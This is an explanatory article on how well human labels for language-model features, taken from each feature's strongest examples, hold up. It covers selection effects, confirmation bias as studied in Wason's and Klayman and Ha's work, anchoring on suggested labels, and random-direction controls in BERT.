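# How reliable are human labels for neural network features read from their strongest examples?

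## How people label a feature from its strongest examples

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers inside it. Much of the work consists of naming the network's units. A researcher picks a unit, collects the inputs on which it responds most strongly, looks for what they share, and writes a short description such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers then use that description as the unit's name in diagrams of how a model arrived at an answer, and in claims that a model contains a unit for deception or for security flaws in code. These claims can be no more reliable than the names, which people often choose after reading a dozen or two short snippets of text.

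### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal case, in which each neuron stands for exactly one concept and a researcher can identify that concept by examining the inputs that activate the neuron.

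Real neurons rarely respond to just one kind of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at any moment.

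A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activations from the long list. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

where x is the layer's activations at one token, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises the total of the f(x) values, which pushes most of them to zero.

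Each direction is a feature, and its f(x) is the feature's activation. Researchers also use "feature" more loosely for any neuron or direction they treat as one unit that may respond to one thing. Some write "latent" or "unit" instead. A feature "fires" on an input when its activation is above zero, or above some stated threshold.

The small Anthropic model had 512 neurons in the layer under study, and the SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 features. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on any one token. Training produces numbered directions without descriptions of what they mean, so somebody still has to find out that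 number 31,164,353 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### The labelling routine

The researcher first runs a large body of text, called a corpus, through the model and records when each feature fires and how strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens in chunks of 256. The choice of corpus limits what anyone will see later. In one SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired on that sample, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

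For each feature, software then ranks the passages by activation and keeps the strongest few, the feature's top examples. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, call this procedure MaxAct and define it as the search for the K passages in the corpus that together give the highest activation. Researchers choose K. A rater, the person who writes or judges labels, often sees between 10 and 25 passages; the examples that Templeton and colleagues print come from each feature's top 20. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses much the same procedure for images, with small patches of aircraft photographs in place of passages. The researchers kept the 50 strongest patches for each feature, then inspected only the 100 features whose top patches had the highest average activation, so activation strength determined both which features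 and which examples they looked at.

The software shows raters a window of text around the token where the feature fires, rather than the whole document, and marks the active words. Anthropic's displays shade tokens from white to orange as activation rises. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for labelling, puts double angle brackets around the active words. In one of its examples, the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in three unrelated sentences. Guided by these marks, most English speakers would label the feature "idioms" within seconds.

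The window of text shown to raters can also leave out part of what activates a feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut their examples to ten tokens on either side of the active one and found that many features no longer fired on their own examples. Something outside the window had presumably helped to activate them, and a rater who saw only the snippet could not have known that.

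*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure for writing the label, used at Google DeepMind. Raters saw features in random order, without knowing which SAE or layer each came from. They decided whether an explanation fitted the feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples", typed it in if they had one, and marked the feature as interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable. Because the instruction emphasises the strongest activations, a rater can follow it and mark a feature "interpretable" without judging the weaker ones.

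### What a dashboard shows besides top examples

Raters usually work from a dashboard, a page that gathers the evidence about one feature. The largest public collection is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where users can search more than 50 million features and similar vectors. Its dashboards show the top examples, the output words that a feature promotes, how often it fires, and a box where visitors can enter their own text to see how the feature responds. The box matters because it lets a rater test a guess on text outside the top examples.

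Many dashboards also include weaker examples, which are worth reading. For instance, the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues found that its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

An activation histogram shows how many of a feature's firings fall at each strength. The top examples occupy a sliver at the right-hand edge, and most of the firings may be far weaker. Bricken and colleagues found that, for a feature they labelled "Arabic script", Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which it fired strongly, but only 25% of those on which it barely fired, and 81% overall. The label is a good one, since Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of the training text, but the strongest examples would give almost no hint that about a fifth of the firings are on something else.

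Another panel lists output words. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how much the feature raises or lowers that token's chance of coming next. For one feature in the survey by Shu and colleagues, the two kinds of evidence agree. The marked passage is about cooking starch, and the promoted words include "food", "Foods" and "consumer". Sometimes only the output words help a rater label the feature. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on various function words and punctuation marks with no shared property a reader could name, but the words it promotes are "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. A rater who saw only the top examples would have called it uninterpretable or invented a pattern.

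Bricken and colleagues' interface also shows the results of ablation, in which the researcher sets the feature to zero and records which of the model's predictions get worse. Unlike a list of passages where the feature fires, these results give evidence of how the feature affects the model's output.

### The two claims inside a label

One feature on Neuronpedia, from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, has two labels, both written by language models. The labels are "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". The shorter label also covers car dashboards, so anyone who uses it is predicting that the feature will fire on those too.

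Anyone who labels a feature claims both that the feature fires when the concept is present and that the concept is present when the feature fires. Either claim can be true without the other. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of when the feature fires, which gives each claim its own measure. Precision is the share of inputs matching the label that make the feature fire, and recall is the share of inputs making the feature fire that match the label.

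EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. Its recall is high but its precision is low, because the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision and low recall. Suppose a researcher checks the broad label against 10,000 passages and gets the following invented counts.

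| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains "stop" | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Passage does not contain "stop" | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90/300, or 30%, and recall is 90/100, or 90%. Accuracy would be useless here because the feature is almost always inactive. The label is correct on 9,780 of 10,000 passages, or 97.8%, but a label that matched no passages would be correct on 99%.

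The top examples all come from the table's "Feature fires" column. A rater who reads them can get some idea of recall, at least among the strong activations, but never sees the 210 passages that contain "stop" where the feature doesn't fire. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a feature for harmful requests. Its top examples may all be harmful requests, but a rater can't tell from them whether the feature fires on harmful requests in general or only on a narrow, arbitrary subset. Top examples alone therefore give no direct evidence about a label's precision.

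The terms used in this area are easy to confuse. Some authors, including Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, start from the concept and treat the feature as its detector. They use "sensitivity" for the first claim, that the feature fires when the concept is present, and "specificity" for the second, that the concept is present when the feature fires. A label's precision is therefore the feature's sensitivity, and its recall is the feature's specificity in their sense. Medical and statistical writers instead use "specificity" for the share of cases without the condition in which a detector does not fire. In the table, specificity is 99.9% (9,690/9,700) by the medical and statistical definition and 90% by the one Bricken and Templeton use.

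Researchers have checked the second claim far more readily than the first, because it needs only a sample of the passages on which the feature fires. Checking the first requires text that contains the concept and was chosen without regard to the feature, and Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble producing such text in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on each. Bricken and colleagues could look for misses directly in Arabic script, because a program can recognise it by its characters. Their feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. "Arabic script" is a fair description of what makes the feature fire, but it overstates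 how much of the script the feature covers.

### Measures of agreement

Precision and recall measure how well a label matches a feature, while separate statistics measure whether two people would give the feature the same label or the same interpretability rating.

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is very common. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 features, and each calls 80 of them interpretable. They both say yes to 70 and both say no to 10, so they agree on 80%. But two people who said yes 80% of the time at random would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 for a shared yes, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for a shared no). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

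kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Negative values mean the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use two other measures. A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For example, the activations of the Arabic feature have a correlation of 0.74 with a computed score for whether the text is in Arabic script. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from differences between raters or noise. If one rater always scores two points higher than another, the correlation between their scores is still 1, but the gap lowers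 an ICC that measures absolute agreement.

### Why people still label by hand

Language models now write most labels because there are too many features for people to label by hand. Bricken and colleagues had one annotator score 162 features and neurons at various activation levels, without knowing which were which, and they describe even that as labour-intensive. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million features left after excluding the 65% or so that were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. At one minute per feature, one person would need about a century of full-time work to label them.

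People still label features by hand, partly because many projects need only a few dozen names. One example is interpreting an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output. According to *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), researchers who interpret these graphs commonly inspect activation patterns by hand, and this remains the bottleneck. That may change, as *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a language model that sorts features into groups for these diagrams. It reports that the model's groups were as interpretable as those made by human annotators, although the scores used for that comparison were also automated.

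Researchers still tend to check automated labels by reading the examples themselves. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no measure of interpretability they trusted more than human judgement. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 200 randomly chosen features from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B and compared their top examples with their labels on Neuronpedia. For 155 of the features (77.5%), they found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the top examples, so the examples could not support a label from either a person or a machine. Among the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Results may well be better for other layers and other SAEs.

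## Selection effects and confirmation bias in reading the strongest examples

A rater who finds that a feature's top examples all concern one subject can still give the feature the wrong name. The top examples may differ from the rest of the feature's firings, so that even a careful reading of them leads to the wrong conclusion. Or the rater may settle on an idea after two or three examples and interpret the rest to fit it. The selection effect follows mathematically from sampling only the strongest firings, and it affects every feature whose strong and weak firings differ. Psychologists have documented confirmation bias in other tasks, but that it affects feature labeling is still largely an inference.

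### What twenty matches out of twenty can show

A rater can use the top examples to estimate how often inputs with very high activations match the label, but the label is a claim about every input that activates the feature, at any strength.

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 passages. The strongest 100 all concern one bridge, and so do 30% of the other 9,900. A rater reads 20 of the top 100, finds the bridge in all 20, and labels the feature with the bridge's name. Across all firings,

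P(match | fires) = 0.01 × 1.00 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.307

The label therefore has a recall of 30.7%, and about seven firings in ten are on something else.

Twenty matches without an exception are decent evidence about the group they came from. If a share e of the top 100 passages were exceptions, the chance of drawing 20 at random and seeing none would be (1 − e)²⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 14%. The rater can therefore be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 14% of the top 100. Most raters read the strongest 20 rather than a random 20, so even this bound does not strictly apply. The calculation also does not cover the other 9,900 passages. Reading all 100 would remove the remaining doubt about the top group but would not make the label any more accurate, because 100 matches in the top 100 are compatible with any overall recall from 1% to 100%.

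The rater would have learned much more from a random sample of 20 drawn from all the firings. It would contain about six matches, and the chance of all 20 matching would be roughly one in 18 billion. Six matches in 20 give a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 12% to 54%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out that the feature responds only to the bridge.

Common practice still tends to rely on the strongest examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the 10 highest-activating sentences for each feature and describes this as the standard choice. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work that found little improvement from using more than 5 to 10 top examples, as one would expect if the extra examples come from the same extreme group. It also describes a method that draws 15 inputs at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. This would work well for the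 invented bridge feature, since only 370 of those 1,000 passages concern the bridge and the rater would see five or six matches in 15. But for a feature that fires on a million passages, the sample would still come from the top 0.1%.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking machine-written labels, divides each feature's examples into four bands by activation strength and takes five from each. With this sampling, about six of the bridge feature's 20 examples would match its label.

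One defence of top examples is that weak activations may be noise with little effect on the model, so a label need only describe the strong ones. This defence holds only if the other activations are weak enough. If the top 100 passages in the example have an average activation of 50 and the rest an average of 2, passages about the bridge account for 44% of the feature's total activation, which is more than their 31% share of the passages but still under half. If the rest average only 0.2, the figure is 80%. A rater can tell which case applies from the activation histogram, but not from the top examples.

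The gap varies among real features and was modest for the Arabic-script feature described earlier. The choice of dataset can also mislead. Researchers found that the top examples of a single neuron in the language model BERT suggested different concepts in different datasets.

### What extreme inputs leave open

A mathematical result about image models supports a similar but more general point. Researchers often study these models with feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting artificial image approximates the unit's ideal input. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much anyone could work out about a unit from such an image.

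Geirhos and colleagues treat the unit as a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A user receives the two images that produce the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and must predict f(x) for a new image. A user who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range between the two values. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, there is another unit of the same general kind, with the same two extreme images and values, on which the method is wrong by at least half the range for some input. The user cannot even be sure whether a new image will produce an activation closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

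The proof covers neural networks, including those trained in the usual way by minimising errors on a dataset. It also covers functions that only rise and functions that curve in only one direction, so knowing even that much about the shape of a unit's function does not help. Extreme inputs are enough only in narrow cases, such as when the unit is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. A user who knows that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes can also tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

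These are worst-case guarantees. They concern the single input on which the prediction is worst, and they require a method to work for every unit of a given kind. Ordinary trained units could be far more predictable, but that has to be tested by experiment. The theorem also assumes that the user has one maximum and one minimum, whereas a labeller has a list of top examples, but the reasoning carries over informally. A list of the 20 strongest passages gives the activation for those 20 and shows that no other passage in the corpus has a higher activation than the twentieth. The other activations could be anything up to that limit, which is why the bridge label's recall could be anywhere between 1% and 100%.

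Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which a unit's visualisation does not match how the unit responds to photographs. In one, they wired six units together so that the final unit responded to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Altering the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's classification accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce almost identical visualisations without changing the accuracy.

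Results this extreme require tampering with the network, but Geirhos and colleagues also found a milder mismatch in an ordinary one. Through the first two-thirds of its layers, a visualisation made for a class such as "cat" produced activity no more like that of real cat photographs than photographs of unrelated things did. Top examples from a dataset avoid this mismatch because they are real inputs, but they can also be manipulated, as other researchers cited by Geirhos and colleagues have shown. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and confirming any findings by other means.

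### Wason's number rule

In the classic experiment on how people test their own ideas, Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule he had in mind. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason said whether each set obeyed the rule. He asked students to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

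The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that rise by two. Every set that rises by two is also in increasing order, so a student who tried only such sets would hear "yes" every time and never discover the mistake.

Six students announced the right rule at their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The six successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule averaged fewer than four. Wason also compared each student's sets with the reasons the student had given. The ratio of sets that clashed with an earlier reason to sets that fitted averaged 1.79 among the successful students and 0.24 among the 22, of whom 15 tried no sets that clashed.

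Students tended to keep their first ideas. Of those 22 students, 18 had already given all or part of their wrong rule as the reason for their first set. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, just over half of the sets they tried next still fitted it. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them, who gave up after 45 minutes, first said that the middle number was the average of the outer two, and then that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gave the third.

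Wason designed the puzzle so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead, so the results don't give a general rate of error. Some students may have assumed, from experience with number-series questions, that only one rule could fit. Of the 13 who announced a single wrong rule, ten found the right one at their next attempt. According to *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, later studies of this kind have mostly confirmed Wason's view that people tend to look for support for a favourite hypothesis, but a person can solve the puzzle without deliberately trying to disprove anything.

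A rater with a page of top examples starts in much the same position as a student given 2, 4, 6 in Wason's experiment. The examples are genuine, and many different rules fit them. But the students had an experimenter to tell them when they were wrong. Wason wrote that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", and the same is true of feature labels. A rater who wrongly labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" and moves on may never learn of the mistake.

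### Which wrong labels positive examples can expose

Psychologists have used "confirmation bias" for several different habits, including dismissing unwelcome evidence and choosing tests that a belief is likely to pass. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what was called confirmation bias is better described as positive testing, in which people look at cases where they expect to find a property or cases already known to have it. This strategy can be sensible, but whether it exposes an error in the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is wrong.

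Their analysis applies directly to labels. A rater can choose test passages on which the feature fires, passages on which it does not fire, passages that match the label, or passages that do not match it. The table shows what the rater can learn from each choice. The last column uses the invented counts given earlier for the label "the word stop".

| Passage chosen because | Result that would contradict the label | Fault exposed | Chance of a contradiction for "the word stop" |
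|---|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on it | It does not match the label | The label misses some firings | 10/100 = 10% |
| It matches the label | The feature is silent | The label covers too much | 210/300 = 70% |
| It does not match the label | The feature fires | The label misses some firings | 10/9,700 = 0.1% |
| The feature is silent on it | It matches the label | The label covers too much | 210/9,900 = 2.1% |

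Someone who reads top examples is using only the first row, and only its strongest cases.

A label can be too narrow, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" for a feature that fires on all kinds of bridges. A rater who tests this label by typing sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge into a dashboard will see the feature fire each time, just as Wason's students kept hearing "yes". The rater can discover the error by reading passages on which the feature fires, if one of them is about a different bridge.

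The opposite mistake is to label a feature "bridges" when it fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge. Every passage on which it fires mentions a bridge, so reading those passages, whether the activation is strong or weak, cannot show that the label is too broad. The rater has to find passages about other bridges, such as the Brooklyn Bridge or Tower Bridge, and notice that the feature does not fire on them.

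A label can also be too narrow in one way and too broad in another. Suppose a rater writes "bridges" for a feature that fires on the landmarks of San Francisco. The label leaves out Alcatraz, where the feature fires, and includes the Brooklyn Bridge, where it doesn't. A rater who sees only examples where the feature fires might come across Alcatraz and change the label to "landmarks". The new label no longer leaves anything out, but it is still too broad, and more examples of the feature firing can't reveal that.

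Selecting the strongest examples also weakens the one test the rater is using. For the invented bridge feature from the start of this section, a passage drawn at random from all firings has a 69% chance of contradicting the label, and three such passages would include at least one contradiction 97% of the time. None of the top 100 passages contradicts the label. Someone who reads only top examples can therefore miss that a label is too narrow, and can never detect that one is too broad.

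Klayman and Ha do not conclude that people should stop testing positively. For rare properties, positive tests are usually the quickest way to find an error. Suppose the label matches about as many inputs as the feature fires on, and call that share of all inputs p. Then

share of matching inputs that are silent = share of non-matching inputs that fire × (1 − p)/p

If p is 1%, the multiplier is 99, so a rater is 99 times as likely to find a mistake in a passage that matches the label as in one that does not. Most SAE features fire on far fewer than 1% of inputs, which makes random text even less useful for finding mistakes. The formula assumes that the label matches about as many inputs as the feature fires on, and people seldom check this before relying on positive tests. Klayman and Ha also show that the advice still holds, with some adjustment, when noise causes even the best possible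 rule to make errors. In that case, one stray firing is evidence against a label but does not disprove it.

Researchers should therefore use both kinds of positive test, reading passages on which the feature fires and trying new ones that match the label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) automates this for image models. The system takes a neuron's top 20 images, has a model propose concepts for them, generates new pictures of each concept, and measures how often the neuron responds. The generated pictures can reveal that a concept is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. The top 20 images may also fail to reveal that a concept is too narrow if the neuron responds more weakly to images outside it.

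Passages that don't match a label test it much better when the rater chooses them to resemble passages that do. Wason observed that his students could have eliminated a wrong rule by trying a set that resembled their earlier successes but broke that rule. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) studied a language model trained to classify central-bank statements. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's activations, and it predicted inflation reasonably well. They then tested it on sentences about inflation and deflation in the number of birds. Its predictions rose and fell with the number of birds too, though somewhat less than with prices. Anyone who had tried only sentences about the economy could have taken the probe as evidence that the model understood economics. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that AI researchers often leave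 their hypotheses unstated, and so don't ask whether they would have seen the same result if the hypothesis were false.

Another remedy is to consider two hypotheses at once. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the number puzzle in which experimenters labelled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of right or wrong. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the puzzle much more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for positive examples of each. Similarly, a labelling form could ask raters to describe what doesn't make the feature fire as well as what does, though nobody appears to have tested whether this would help.

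### Anchoring on a suggested label

Many raters now start with a suggested label. Neuronpedia's dashboards show a machine-written label beside the examples, so a visitor can read it before looking at them. Psychologists call the resulting bias towards the suggested label anchoring.

The closest evidence for feature labels comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked three interpretability researchers to judge machine-written explanations of features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Their software collected three language models' explanations of each feature and grouped similar phrases. Two researchers studied the passages before the phrases, while the third, who had the most experience, read the phrases first.

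For one feature, the leading phrase was "missing". The third researcher searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and decided the explanation needed revision. Later, the researcher noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same happened with two other features. Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring and report no such effect in the other two researchers.

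The suggestion seems to have led one researcher to reject good labels by taking a word too literally, though one might expect suggestions to make people accept bad ones. Another researcher in the study, who could not make sense of a feature from the passages alone, borrowed the suggested phrase "careful examination of records", checked it against the passages, found several mismatches and rejected it. A suggestion can evidently help a rater who tests it.

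This evidence is thin because it comes from one person and three features. The researchers chose their own reading order, so the third researcher may have differed from the others for reasons unrelated to the order. The third researcher was also the only one to consult the automated scores when confirming that an explanation was good, and never changed a judgement because of them. This researcher took high scores as confirmation, and reread the passages after low scores but found nothing new. This behavior is consistent with defending a first impression, but also with the first impressions being correct.

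Kim and colleagues recommend that software make users examine the evidence before it shows any suggestion. Their own interface does not fully follow this advice, because when users compare two similar features, it deliberately places the best-scoring explanation above the passages as a starting point for interpretation.

Studies of people who sort social-media posts into fixed categories give mixed evidence on whether a model's suggestions bias them. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators decided whether posts were sponsored, some with explanations from ChatGPT. The explanations improved agreement between annotators on almost every measure. But people who labelled posts both with and without explanations also agreed more with the model's answers when they had them, which suggests that the explanations changed how they decided. The results of *Investigating label suggestions for opinion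 mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) are more reassuring. People who received suggested labels agreed with each other more and were more accurate, and they corrected so many of the suggestions that the researchers thought them fairly resistant to the model's mistakes.

These posts had reasonably clear correct answers. Features often don't, so raters may find it harder to correct a suggested label for a feature. Two raters who have read the same suggestion also don't label independently, so if both write "references to missing items", some of their agreement may come from the suggestion.

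### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether, or how much, confirmation bias changes the labels people give to features. The case that it does rests on number puzzles, studies of text annotation and the observations by Kim and colleagues. The inference from psychology is plausible because reading top examples has the main ingredients of Wason's task. Interpretability researchers might resist the bias better than undergraduates, or their expertise might lead them to see more patterns.

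Researchers could test this without much difficulty by building features that respond to known rules, then randomly assigning raters to see a plausible but wrong label before the examples, after them, or not at all. Comparing each group's final labels with the known rules would measure anchoring. Giving some raters only the top examples and others a sample of all firings would separate the effect of selection from the effect of the raters' own bias.

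Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *TWO4TWO*, tested people's judgements about an image classifier against known answers. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, one with its arms set inwards and the other outwards, and arranged for colour and rotation to also help a classifier tell the animals apart. Thirty people with academic degrees then studied a grid of 150 pictures and judged whether particular patterns mattered to the classifier. The pictures were sorted into five columns by the classifier's predictions, from confident predictions of one animal to confident predictions of the other.

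Of these participants, 83% correctly said that the position of the arms mattered, and 83% and 90% correctly rejected two patterns that played no part. Only 43% recognised the subtler role of colour, and 47% that of rotation, even though the participants had two advantages that labellers often lack. They saw borderline cases as well as extreme ones, and they did not have to think of the patterns themselves.

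The designers deliberately made those causes hard to notice, so the percentages don't measure how often people overlook things in real models. The study also can't show why people missed them. Some may have stopped looking once they found the arms, which would resemble the early stopping in Wason's puzzle, but others may have looked carefully and still missed them.

### Labels as predictions that can fail

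If a label is a hypothesis, the remedy for confirmation bias is to state it in a form that evidence could contradict. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made this case to the whole field, arguing that researchers relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. They warned that visual inspection could "serve as a Rorschach test for a researcher", reinforcing what the researcher already believed.

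Their first cautionary example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. Other researchers had found that replacing the model's learned weights with random ones hardly changed many of these maps. The maps tended to highlight the edges of objects, which people find meaningful, so they looked convincing whether or not they had anything to do with the model.

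Leavitt and Morcos identify three assumptions that a striking example from a single neuron encourages: that the example is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. The first assumption could fail for a hypothetical neuron that detects visual static. A program searching for that neuron's ideal input might return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite it.

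The hypothesis that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function can't be refuted, because "foundation" has no testable meaning. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding a few would explain little. A stronger version predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also specifies what researchers should find instead if the network spreads this information across many neurons.

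By this standard, "this is a deception feature" is a weak hypothesis when it rests on 20 deceptive passages among the top examples. It amounts to saying that some strong firings are on deception. A stronger version would include numerical predictions, made before any testing, that could each turn out to be wrong. It might predict that the feature will fire on at least 80% of new deceptive passages and fewer than 1% of honest passages about the same subjects, and that deception will appear in at least 70% of a random sample of all its firings. These thresholds are illustrative and would depend on what the label is for.

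Even a label that passed all these tests would describe only when the feature fires. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known neuron that tracked whether the sentiment of a text was positive or negative. When other researchers disabled it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

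## What people find in random sentences, random directions and untrained networks

A shared theme in a feature's top examples is evidence for a label only if people would seldom find such a theme in material with no learned feature behind it. Researchers can check this with a random control, in which they put such material through the same procedure and count how often raters or automated scorers still find something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience control in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to predict emotional situations, because they had deliberately run many comparisons without correcting for their number.

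### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used random controls to check the patterns that people find by reading sentences. BERT is an early language model from Google. Its last layer can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers, called activations, one per neuron, and the researchers ranked sentences by these activations.

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, including Eric Clapton's "Angel" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. A rater might reasonably have labelled the neuron "song titles". Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, the same neuron's top sentences opened with dates. One described Everton's talks about a new stadium in June 2006, and another described an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber in September 1940. These sentences suggested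 the label "historical events", or perhaps "sentences that begin with a date". In a third corpus, of 198,085 sentences from online novels, the neuron's top sentences described characters pulling a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

The model was the same in all three cases. A rater who saw examples from only one corpus would have found them consistent and had no reason to doubt the label.

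Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared how strongly the top ten sentences from different corpora activated the same neuron. For a given neuron and pair of corpora, the two ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron less than any of the ten from the other, so a neuron's "top examples" were often only the strongest in a particular corpus.

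### The blind test

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, from English Wikipedia, bringing the total to 624,712 sentences. Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. A random direction combines the neurons with random weights, so there is no particular reason to expect it to represent anything meaningful in the network.

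For each set, two annotators noted any property of subject, wording or structure that at least three sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the software had selected them.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
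| Top for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

A neuron's top sentences clearly have more in common than random sentences do, but so do the top sentences for a random direction. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, since almost any direction would have produced a pattern too. The percentages are rough, because 20 sets out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 93%, but nothing suggests that neurons did better than random directions.

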